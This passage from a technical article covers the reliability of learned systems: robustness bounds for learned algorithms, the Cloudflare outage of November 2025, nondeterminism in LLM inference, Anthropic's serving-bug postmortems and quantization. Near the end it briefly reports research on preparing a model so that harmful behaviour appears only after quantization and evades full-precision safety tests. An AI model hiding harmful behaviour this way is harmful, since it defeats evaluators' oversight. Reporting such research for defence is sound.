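Randomness improves the trade-off. If the device picks its moment at random from a suitable distribution, the bounds for λ = 1/2 and B = 100 fall to about 1.27 and 2.61 on average. (The 2018 paper gave 2.58 for the second figure, and *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) repeated its formula before Kumar and colleagues corrected it, so even proved bounds are worth rechecking.) More detailed predictions do not remove the trade-off. In *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026), the model gives a probability for every possible length.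 Any rule that loses only on the order of √B when those probabilities are right can lose at least on the order of B log B when they are wrong.

These bounds assume that making a prediction uses no resources. If running the model used 5 units of energy, a one-second idle period would use 6 units instead of 1, which exceeds the bound of 3. Zhao and colleagues propose including the resources used by each prediction in the rule's total, but most published results leave them out.

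### A limit for learned caching

Caching policies are measured by their number of misses, which are requests that the cache cannot answer. A policy that always evicts the page with the latest predicted next use is 1-consistent, because with perfect predictions it makes the ideal choice every time. With bad predictions, the ratio of its misses to the minimum possible has no limit. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit with a method called Guard, which overrides the model only when there is evidence of a mistake.

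Suppose a full cache holds pages A, B and C, and the model evicts A to make room for D. If the next request is for A, the eviction was a mistake, because B and C are still in the cache and have not been requested. Guard brings A back, evicts B or C at random, and protects A from eviction for the rest of the current phase. A phase ends when the cache has to evict a page and every page it held at the start of the phase has been requested or evicted. Perfect predictions never lead to this kind of mistake, so Guard never intervenes and the policy stays 1-consistent.

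For a cache of k pages, Chen and colleagues prove a robustness of 2H + 2, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1), which grows roughly as the logarithm of k. The proof assumes a cache of fixed size in which every miss costs the same, and it bounds the average over Guard's random choices. Given perfect predictions, the underlying policy must also evict any page that the ideal policy would drop before its next use ahead of any page it would keep until then. LearnedCache predicts something slightly different, whether a program will use a page within a set time, so the theorem does not automatically cover it.

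The bound is loose for large caches. A 10 GiB cache, the size of the memory in LearnedCache's database tests, holds about 2.6 million pages, which gives a bound of about 33 times the fewest possible misses. No policy can miss more than 100% of requests, so this bound is useful only if the ideal policy would miss less than about 3%. Measured results are much better. On 13 standard memory recordings, a learned policy called LRB had 1.28 times the fewest possible misses on average, and Guard reduced this to 1.17. Evicting the least recently used page, a common rule that uses no learning, gave 1.48.

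In weighted caching, some pages take more resources to fetch than others. For this problem, *Stochastic Weighted Caching with Per-Request Predictions* (2026) uses an older method to combine a predictive policy with one that uses no predictions. The combined policy achieves the better of the two policies' guarantees, up to a constant factor.

### Why guarantees do not multiply

A system made of two components with ratios of 2 and 3 can have a ratio above 6. Each ratio compares a component's result with the best possible result on the input it received, and an earlier component may have made that input unnecessarily hard.

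In a hypothetical website, ten servers each start with an empty cache, and users request each of 100 files ten times. A load balancer tries to give every server the same number of requests. It sends one request for each file to each server, so every server gets exactly 100 requests and its cache must load all 100 files, which makes 1,000 misses in total. No cache could have done better with the requests it received, and the load is perfectly even, so both components have a ratio of 1. However, if the balancer had assigned ten files to each server and sent every request for a file to the same server, the load would have been just as even, with only 100 misses.

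Zhao and colleagues give conditions under which guarantees do combine. In the additive case, the cost of the system is the sum of its components' costs. There must be a number β, greater than 0 and at most 1, such that

OPT(system) ≥ β · (OPT₁ + OPT₂ + …),

and each component's bound must hold whatever the other components have already done. The system's robustness is then at most the largest component robustness divided by β. If a laptop's drive and radio both use the power-down rule with λ = 1/2, and neither affects when the other is idle, β is 1 and the total energy is at most three times the minimum. If they affect each other so much that their separate minimums add up to twice the system's minimum, β is 1/2 and the limit is six times.

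In the cascaded case, each component's output shapes the next one's input, and only the last component's cost counts. For every link in the chain there must be a finite number dᵢ such that

OPTᵢ₊₁ ≤ dᵢ · OPTᵢ.

This limits how much harder one stage can make the next stage's problem. If the last component's robustness rₘ also holds for every input the earlier stages can produce, then

average system cost ≤ rₘ · d₁ · d₂ · … · dₘ₋₁ · OPT₁.

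This formula does not include the robustness of the earlier components. In the website example, OPT₁ is 100 requests on the busiest server and OPT₂ is 1,000 misses, so d₁ must be at least 10. Somebody has to work out d₁ for each pair of components, because it does not follow from their separate guarantees.

Smoothness carries over only if a small change in one component's output causes a limited change in the next one's input. Ordinary software often breaks this condition. The refund program described earlier pays at a fraud score of 0.19 and refuses at 0.21, so a small error in the score can reverse the decision. Agents have the same problem at every step because they act on their own earlier output.

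### Proved bounds and operational safeguards

A proved bound holds for every input that meets its assumptions, including inputs nobody has tried. Most deployed systems rely instead on operational safeguards. Engineers expect these safeguards to limit harm and can measure their results.

Google's Autopilot sets memory and processor limits for jobs in the company's data centres. A limit that is too high wastes machine capacity, and a memory limit that is too low can get a task killed. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned recommender that keeps many simple models and regularly picks the one that would have worked best on a job's past usage. The recommender adds a safety margin to each limit, and the job's owner can set upper and lower bounds. Engineers test new recommenders without applying their limits, then release them gradually.

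Jobs using the learned recommender left 23% of their memory unused on average, compared with 46 to 60% for jobs with manual limits. In samples of 5,000 jobs over a month, Google counted 98 job-days seriously affected by memory kills with the learned recommender, and 807 and 994 in two samples with manual limits. Google did not assign jobs to these groups at random, but among 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot, job-days with at least one memory kill fell from 348 in the month before the switch to 48 in the month after.

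None of this limits the damage from the next mistake. If a new version of a program suddenly needs ten times its usual memory, the safety margin may not be enough to keep its tasks running. Google can accept this because most large services run many copies of each task, and a load balancer sends traffic to the copies that are still running.

*Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2020), a learned component for databases, comes closer to a guarantee because it restricts what the model can choose. A database's query optimizer decides how to carry out a query, for instance which method to use for combining two tables, and this choice can greatly affect how long the query takes. Bao keeps the existing optimizer and trains a model to choose among 48 sets of hints, such as "do not use loop joins". Every valid set leads to a correct answer, so a wrong prediction can only waste time.

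The wasted time has no proved limit, however. Disabling loop joins made one test query three times as fast and another almost 50 times as slow. When Marcus and colleagues added a set of hints whose plans were 100 times slower than the best, Bao chose it once and then never again. That is impressive learning, but a user would still have had to wait for that one query. (Some learned caches restrict the model in a similar way, by letting an old heuristic select a few candidates for eviction. *Toward Robust and Efficient ML-Based GPU Caching for Modern Inference* (2025) points out that this makes them steadier but limits the gains, because the heuristic may leave out the best page to evict.)

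Later database work offers stronger safeguards. In a short 2022 summary of *Bao*, Marcus and colleagues describe options for turning the model off for individual queries and for testing plans offline. *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) adopts a new plan only after an offline run confirms that it beats the default. This prevents slowdowns as long as the data stay similar to those used in the test. *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization* (2025) calculates upper limits on running time that hold with a chosen probability, a weaker guarantee than a limit that holds for every input. *RELOAD* (April 2026) still described slowdowns on individual queries as an obstacle to commercial use.

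### What a bound for language model output would need

All the proved bounds above apply to well-defined predictions, such as an idle time or a page's next use. They require a way to measure the prediction's error and a way to compare the algorithm's performance with the best possible, OPT. Free-form text doesn't come with either. For example, if a model writes that a backup "should finish around lunchtime" and it finishes at 2:15, the size of the error depends on how someone interprets the sentence. When the text is the product, as with a chatbot's answer about refunds, there may also be no agreed OPT.

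Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that a guarantee would need an adapter, software that converts the text into the kind of value the theorem requires. What the adapter must guarantee depends on the theorem. The power-down rule's bound of 3 holds for any predicted number, so the adapter would only have to return some number in time, whatever the text contained. If the reply was empty or contained an attacker's instructions, the adapter could return 0. The bound would still hold if the supplier replaced the model, because it does not depend on the model's quality. But it would cover only that device's energy use, and would not make the text safe for any other purpose.

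The bound of 1.5 for correct predictions would apply only if the adapter also preserved the text's meaning. Suppose the model correctly predicts an idle time of "3 minutes", but the adapter drops the unit and passes on 3 seconds. The device then stays on for all 180 seconds and uses 1.8 times the minimum energy. As with the refund program's fraud score, a range check would not catch this error.

The model would also have to be accurate, and Zhao and colleagues found no proof that any particular language model meets the conditions of such a theorem on all the inputs the theorem covers. The closest case they discuss is work by Nagawanshi and colleagues on data streams. Its theorems assume a predictor that can identify the most frequent items, and its experiments use ChatGPT and Gemini as the predictor. The experiments show how those models performed on the tested streams, but do not prove that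 the models satisfy the assumption on other streams.

A developer might also want to let the model's confidence set λ, but the adapter would then need a lower limit on λ, fixed in advance. Zhao and colleagues warn that the probability a language model assigns to its own text may not match the chance that the text is correct. Without a limit, a confident but wrong reply could set λ to 0.01 and raise the worst case to 101 times the minimum. With a limit of 1/4, for example, the worst case would be at most five times the minimum, however confident the model was.

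## Input data, hidden dependencies and the Cloudflare outage

The bounds in the previous section limit the harm from a wrong prediction, but they assume that the model gets its inputs and that the program around it keeps running. Other software, often maintained by another team, prepares those inputs, and a change to that software can disable a working model.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem from its authors' experience at Google. Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work a shortcut creates later. The paper argues that learned components build up extra debt because data shapes their behaviour and dependencies on data are hard to trace. A compiler can list every function that calls a given function, but few tools can list every model that uses a given database column.

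### Five dependencies

Entanglement means that no input to a model is independent of the others. Sculley and colleagues summarise it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and apply it to combinations of models as well as to features. Suppose three spam filters vote on 100 emails. Each gets ten wrong, but no two get the same email wrong, so the majority is always right. The team then replaces one filter with a better one that gets only five wrong, but all five are emails that another filter also gets wrong. The majority now makes five mistakes, even though the only change was to a more accurate filter.

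*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect in a system that detects cars and pedestrians. One model estimated distances from a pair of camera images, and separate detectors used the estimates. The researchers replaced the distance model with one that had a lower error on their chosen measure (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors. With one type of detector, the score for finding cars fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100. The new model was better at close range but worse at long range, where most of the cars were.

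With the same type of detector, the pedestrian detection score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose positions had become noisier. When the researchers trained it on nearby pedestrians alone, the new distance model raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20. Retraining therefore does not always prevent entanglement, but a team that finds the cause can sometimes fix the problem. The loss for cars was small and came partly from the error measure, which gave more weight to accuracy where the car detector needed it least.

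A correction cascade begins when a team trains a model to correct an existing model's output instead of training a standalone model. Suppose a delivery company's model predicts that parcels to an island will take three days, but they take five. The island team trains a second model, which learns to add two days. If the main team later retrains its model to account for islands, that model predicts five days and the correction raises this to seven. Each team can now make the result worse by improving its own model, which Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock. They recommend giving the main model the features it needs to tell the cases apart, or training a separate model.

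How much a repair to one component helps can also depend on the other components in the chain. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) reports that, in the photo-captioning system described earlier, repairs to the language model increased the number of satisfactory captions by only 3%, because most captions with language mistakes had other faults too. Repairs to the ranker, which chooses the final caption, increased the number by 27%.

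Undeclared consumers are programs that use a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. For example, the shop's refund program writes "low risk" in a customer's file. If the credit team offers deferred payment to everyone with that label, a change to the fraud model will also change who gets credit. Restricting access to the label would force the credit team to ask before using it.

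A data dependency is unstable when the meaning or quality of the input changes over time. For example, a model that predicts ice cream sales might be trained on readings from a weather service that reports temperatures two degrees too high. When the service corrects the error, the model starts to underestimate sales. A team can protect itself by keeping a fixed version of the input until it has tested the new one, but the fixed version gradually goes out of date.

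Feedback loops arise when a model influences the data it later learns from. If a shop cancels every order its fraud model rejects, it never finds out which of those customers were honest, and the next version of the model trains without data on them. Approving a small random share of rejected orders would provide the missing data, but would also let some fraud through. Sculley and colleagues also describe hidden loops between separate systems. If one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, a change to either affects what visitors click, and therefore what both programs learn.

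There is less evidence on how common these dependencies are. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* and identified 31 types of such debt, including undeclared consumers and feedback loops. They class the 2015 paper as a conceptual essay. Recupito, Pecorelli and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53 practitioners for *Technical Debt in AI-Enabled Systems*. Most of those who answered had rarely or never encountered undeclared consumers, yet 30 of 37 rated them a severe problem, mainly for security reasons. Their apparent rarity is hard to interpret, because by definition the model's team does not know about them. Opinions on correction cascades were divided, and the survey did not cover entanglement, unstable data or feedback loops.

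### From a permissions change to a crash

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 began with an unstable data dependency. Cloudflare's proxy passes each web request through several modules. One of them, Bot Management, contains the model that produces bot scores and reads a feature file listing the model's features. Bots change their behaviour constantly, so Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

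Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the outage the same day. The feature file came from a query to ClickHouse, database software that spreads each table over many machines. Programs normally use a combined view of each table in a database called "default", while the underlying pieces are stored in another called "r0". To control each user's queries more precisely, engineers deployed a change at 11:05 UTC that let users see the tables in r0 as well. The query for the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. It had previously returned only the columns in default, but after the change it also returned those in r0, which filled the file with duplicates.

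The query depended on a fact about permissions that was not written in it. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), based on interviews with engineers who run machine learning systems, describes undocumented "tribal knowledge" about data pipelines as a recurring problem.

To save time, the bot module reserves memory in advance for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, well under the limit, but the new file contained more than 200. (Cloudflare also writes that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120, so the file may normally have held more rows than the model used.) The module's code detected the excess and produced an error. It then called "unwrap", a Rust command that crashes the program if the result of an operation is an error. The program crashed, and visitors to the affected sites got an error page.

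### Errors from one proxy, zeros from the other

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. FL2 crashed and returned errors. FL kept running without errors but gave all its traffic an invalid bot score of 0.

Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a scale on which 1 means that a request almost certainly came from a bot and 99 that it almost certainly came from a person. A score of 0 is reserved for requests that were not evaluated. A customer's rule that blocked all low scores would therefore have blocked every visitor, and Cloudflare confirms that customers with blocking rules would have seen large numbers of false positives, or real visitors treated as bots. A rule that blocked only a score of 1 would have let every bot through. Customers who did not use the score in their rules noticed no effect.

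The old proxy's silent failure still helped Cloudflare during the emergency. At about 13:05, engineers switched two internal services to the old proxy. It had the same bad file, but the switch reduced the damage because a missing bot score does little harm to a service that can work without one.

### Why the diagnosis took two hours

The first errors appeared at 11:28 according to Cloudflare's timeline, or 11:20 according to its summary. An automated test raised an alarm at 11:31. Engineers did not become confident until 13:37 that the feature file was the trigger.

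Cloudflare at first suspected a flood of malicious traffic, partly because the network kept recovering, which is unusual for an internal bug. Engineers were introducing the new permissions gradually, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database cluster ran it, and every five minutes the network could fail or recover. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services from outside, describes the same tests succeeding and failing from one refresh to the next. Cloudflare had also seen several large attacks shortly before. Its status page, which ran on another company's equipment, failed at the same time by coincidence, and some engineers took this as a sign of a coordinated attack.

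Several services were failing at once, and the first clear symptom also misled engineers. Workers KV, a storage service that depends on the proxy, was returning errors, so the team spent time limiting traffic and accounts there. The crash message quoted by Cloudflare showed that "unwrap" had met an error, but it did not refer to a feature file or a limit. A message such as "feature file exceeds 200 entries" would probably have shortened the search.

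Cloudflare's own security systems then slowed the repair. Cloudflare acknowledged in its December 2025 plan that login systems had kept staff from tools they needed. Many customers also could not reach their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's product for checking whether a visitor is human, which the outage had disabled.

At 14:24, engineers stopped the production of new files, and by 14:30 they had sent an older, correct file to the whole network. Customers then tried to log in all at once and overloaded the control panel until about 15:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

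### An outage without a wrong prediction

The model's predictions did not cause the outage. FL2 crashed while loading the list of features, and FL's zeros were not predictions from the model. A hand-written blocklist that Cloudflare sent out every five minutes could have crashed the proxy in the same way. A similar outage followed on 5 December, when a change to a security tool exposed a different bug. According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic.

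Machine learning contributed indirectly to the outage. Bots keep adapting, which is a form of distribution shift, so the model needed fresh features. Cloudflare supplied them by sending each new file to its entire network at once.

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined about a decade of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, and found that most had more to do with running software across many machines than with machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) reports that 40% of the outages in that study were inherent to distributed systems and 30% were inherent to machine learning. These figures probably undercount silent failures, because engineers write reports only about failures that somebody notices. *ML Outage Fable* (Underwood, 2021) warns that the quality of a model's predictions is hard to monitor and that the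 public is often the first to detect a problem.

The Cloudflare outage is strong evidence that a database setting can take down the service around a thoroughly tested model. It cannot add to the figures above, because it is a single incident and outsiders could measure its effects but not its internal cause.

### Checking the feature file

After the outage, Cloudflare promised to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks files from users. Programmers expect users to send malformed files, but they tend to trust files from their own company's database. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) had already recommended automatic checks of basic facts about a model's configuration, and its first example was the number of features.

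The bot module checked that number but had no safe action to take when the check failed. In the guardrail framework from the section on kernels, it had a rule but no REPLACE action. Cloudflare wrote in December that the module should have fallen back on validated defaults, and that the proxy should have let traffic through even if the module failed.

A limit on size is also a weak check. A file with 120 entries, each feature listed twice, would have passed, and the model might then have produced wrong scores without raising an error. A better test would reject duplicate names and compare each file with the previous one. McGlohon recommends looking for anomalies in feature data and testing each new version of a model on labelled examples. For bot detection, that could mean using every new file to score a few thousand requests of known origin before sending it to any proxy.

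Cloudflare also promised more kill switches, which turn off a feature across the whole network. These would have been of limited help in November, because engineers must first know which feature to turn off. They did not know until 13:37, more than two hours into the outage's three worst hours. A switch used then would have saved most of the remaining 50 minutes, or more if someone had tried it earlier on a guess.

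In May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) reported that the work was complete. It now releases most configuration changes gradually, as it already did with software. Automated reviewers flag any use of "unwrap" outside tests and build scripts. Engineers have backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November change would affect only a small percentage of traffic. The new design makes that prediction reasonable, but the company does not describe a test that repeated the fault.

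### Open, closed or stale

When a component fails, the program that depends on it can fail open, carrying on without the component; fail closed, refusing the request; or fail stale, continuing to use the last data that worked. The choice between failing open and failing closed is a trade-off between security and reliability (Surfing Complexity, *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage*, 2025).

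Failing closed suits decisions where a wrong approval is worse than a delay. During the November outage, Cloudflare's Access service, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, showed an error page to anyone whose identity it could not check, so legitimate employees were locked out too. Failing open suits services that remain useful without the failed component. Cloudflare's email filter lost access to one source of sender reputation data that day, but it kept delivering mail while catching less spam.

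For bot detection, Cloudflare now falls back to an old file ("fail stale") and, if no usable one exists, lets traffic through without a bot check ("fail open"). With this policy in November, the proxies would have used a file about three hours old, roughly 35 updates behind. Some new bots would have got through, but the sites would have stayed online. Using an old file would be dangerous for a list of stolen passwords or cancelled access cards, because any added since the file was made would still be accepted. A "last known good" file may also contain faults that the checks in use at the time missed. Falling back to it makes the original fault easy to overlook, so the system needs an alarm and a maximum age for the file.

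Failing open is difficult when other programs act on the missing value. The old proxy let requests continue with a score of 0, and customers' rules then blocked them. Cloudflare's December plan suggested giving such traffic a "passable classification" instead. That would get visitors past the rules, but if the classification is an ordinary score, later programs will record unchecked requests as human. A separate "no score" marker avoids this, provided that each customer decides how their rules should handle it.

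Some customers chose to fail open during the outage. ThousandEyes saw them begin to redirect visitors straight to their own servers at about 11:48, after Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. They lost bot detection and Cloudflare's nearby copies of their pages. For the social network X, the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds, while from Seattle it only doubled, to 8.3. Some organisations stayed off Cloudflare for more than a day. Krebs on Security (2025) advised companies to find out who had approved such emergency changes and whether anyone planned to reverse them, and to choose a fallback before the next outage.

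## How the software that runs a model can change its answers

The Cloudflare outage began with a change to a model's input data. A language model's answers can also change when its input and weights stay the same, because every layer of the serving stack affects the calculation.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. When a request reaches the supplier, a router sends it to a server, which batches it with other users' requests to make better use of the hardware. The server does the model's arithmetic with small programs called numerical kernels (unrelated to the operating system kernel), which a compiler has translated into instructions for a particular chip. The arithmetic gives a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler picks one. The server adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

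A setting called temperature controls how random the sampler's choice of token is. At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the same request should always give the same text, but in practice the text often varies.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers keep only a limited number of digits of a fractional number. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

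A model adds up thousands of products for each value it computes. With a large batch, each core of a graphics chip (GPU) can compute a whole sum in order. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits a sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, shows that a language model's answers to the same prompt vary mainly because the server's batch size varies. Many engineers had blamed cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but the kernels that run the model normally combine partial totals in a fixed order, and a server that receives exactly the same batch returns exactly the same result. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that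 moment, which a user can neither see nor control.

The rounding differences are tiny, and most have no effect on the text. They matter when two tokens are almost equally probable, because they can then change which token ranks higher. The model continues from whichever token the sampler picked, so everything after it can change too.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

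The company fixed this by writing kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The usual method might split 1,000 values into four equal parts on a quiet server and into more or fewer parts on a busy one. The new kernels always use parts of 256 values, with a smaller one at the end. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 60% longer, but the engineers had not put much effort into making the kernels fast.

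Repeatable answers are useful for debugging and testing, but they are no more accurate, because doing the arithmetic in a fixed order repeats the same rounding errors. A different chip or software version can still give a different answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all affect the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. A rounding difference in an early step can change the later steps and the conclusion. A small difference between two models' benchmark scores may therefore come partly from the hardware they ran on.

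### Three bugs at Anthropic

Rounding differences occur even when a stack is working as designed. In August and September 2025, bugs in Anthropic's stack made some answers from its Claude models clearly worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, describes three overlapping bugs. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on each.

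The first bug was in the router. On 5 August it began sending some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent more ordinary requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The router also tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished releasing the fix on its own platforms on 16 September.

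The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on its TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic removed the configuration from the last affected model on 2 September. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted an earlier notice that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours after an update to the serving software, on dates that match this bug.

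The third bug was in the compiler for Google's chips and affected the choice of tokens. Claude's sampler chooses only from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, for example, 99%. The model is too large for one chip, so several chips work together to find those tokens. Claude computed the probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip runs 32-bit operations faster. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as the most probable sometimes did not, and that token was dropped altogether. As a simplified illustration, one step might calculate the highest probability as 0.4012 and keep only tokens that reach it. If another step has rounded the same token's probability to 0.401, that token is excluded.

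Anthropic had found this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which exposed a different bug in "approximate top-k", a fast operation for finding the most probable tokens. The operation was supposed to be imprecise only about the least likely candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

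Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar problems. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. It then switched to an exact version of the operation, which had become fast enough to use.

### Why the evaluations missed them

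Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and tried its changes on small groups of users first. It says these checks missed the bugs because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, the evaluations were noisy, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

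A benchmark could have detected little of the routing error's effect. Suppose the error made affected answers wrong ten percentage points more often. Overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.08 points when the error affected 0.8% of requests, and by only 1.6 points at the peak of 16%. On a test of 1,000 questions that a model answers with 80% accuracy, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point. A benchmark run on a correctly configured server would not have been affected by the error at all.

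Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 9 September that the company had fixed two bugs, which detailed user reports had helped to isolate. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, added a test for unexpected characters, and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

InfoQ (2025) quoted Mike Hearn, a reader of the forum Hacker News, who criticised the apparent absence of unit tests and the plan to rely even more on evaluations. The criticism is fair for the third bug. Finding the largest numbers in a list has a complete specification, like sorting, so a test could have checked it exactly. However, the test would have had to run the compiled code at many batch sizes, because the same operation gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

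### Later reports from suppliers

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, a month later. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported several small causes rather than one large one. The team tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines and removed those machines. It also found a bug in constrained sampling, which forces a model's output into a required format. The bug pushed the model into unfamiliar sequences of tokens, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. OpenAI estimated that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

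In April 2026 Anthropic published another postmortem, but this time the faults were in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code respond faster. It reversed the decision on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released code meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it had made its earlier choices.
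- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

The second change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Anthropic reports that the API and the software running the model were unaffected, so a company calling the same models directly would not have been affected. Users of Claude Code could not tell which layer was causing the problem. As in 2025, Anthropic at first had trouble separating their complaints from normal variation.

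### Silent errors in open serving software

These accounts come from companies describing their own systems. Outsiders can more easily study bugs in open-source serving software. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 silent errors reported in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was plausible text that scored worse on benchmarks. In the 70 resolved cases, 30.6% of the causes were in the serving framework, 25.5% in the code for a particular model and 24.5% in numerical kernels. The other 19.4% were rounding problems with no logical mistake.

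A bug in vLLM, a program for running language models, changed the answers of Google's open model Gemma 3. When asked for the total price of a food order, the model correctly answered $29 in a reference program but answered $100 in vLLM. Most of the model's layers should use only nearby text, while every sixth layer also uses text further back, but vLLM restricted all of them to nearby text. Accuracy on one benchmark fell by almost 30% without any error message, and developers took three months to find the cause.

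Ekka automates the search by comparing the values inside the faulty program with those in a trusted one. To distinguish bugs from normal rounding, it divides the faulty program's deviation by the trusted program's rounding error, measured against a high-precision run. Working components had ratios near 1, while faulty ones ranged from 3.1 to 1,093. On 17 real bugs, Ekka identified the right component on its first attempt 80% of the time, and each case cost under $30. It needs a person to notice that something is wrong and to supply the trusted program.

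Severe failures are easier to notice. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) analysed 156 serious incidents at a large provider and found that automatic systems detected about 74% of them. Like Google's outage figures, the incident count probably misses many silent errors.

### Quantization

Suppliers sometimes reduce precision on purpose through quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. This saves memory and often time. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4 GB at 4 bits. Only the 4-bit version could fit in a phone with 8 GB of memory.

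Four bits can represent only 16 values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.3. Practical methods use a separate scale for each small group of weights, which reduces the error but does not remove it. Unlike the rounding caused by batch size, this error is built into the model and affects every request.

The effect is easier to detect with some prompts than with others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a very small model. When prompts allowed many plausible replies, 42% of the 4-bit model's answers could be identified as 4-bit output. With more predictable prompts, the figure was 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%. A benchmark of short, predictable answers could therefore miss changes that users would see in longer text. In extreme cases, a quantized model stops working. In one coding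 test, a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced a word followed by a string of exclamation marks.

Small devices need their own tests for this reason. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of quantized model files that do not work, cites a benchmark of 28 downloadable versions on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. Some versions had only 3 bits per weight. The benchmark covered accuracy, speed and energy use. Refusals of harmful requests depend on the same rounded weights, but an average accuracy score does not measure them. A company that ships a 4-bit model on a phone should repeat its safety tests on that version.

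An attacker can also exploit the difference. *Broken on Arrival* cites research showing that someone can prepare a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization, including in a file format that people commonly use to run models on their own computers. The full-precision model can pass a safety test that the quantized version would fail. (Flaws in the serving libraries themselves are a separate security problem.)

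### Testing which model an endpoint serves

Several companies may host the same open model. Customers see only the text that comes back, so they may not know whether a host has quantized the model, misconfigured it or replaced it with a cheaper one. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, from ndurner's personal newsletter, reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b initially scored 6.3 percentage points lower on a science benchmark through Amazon's service than through the leading host. Later scores were higher.

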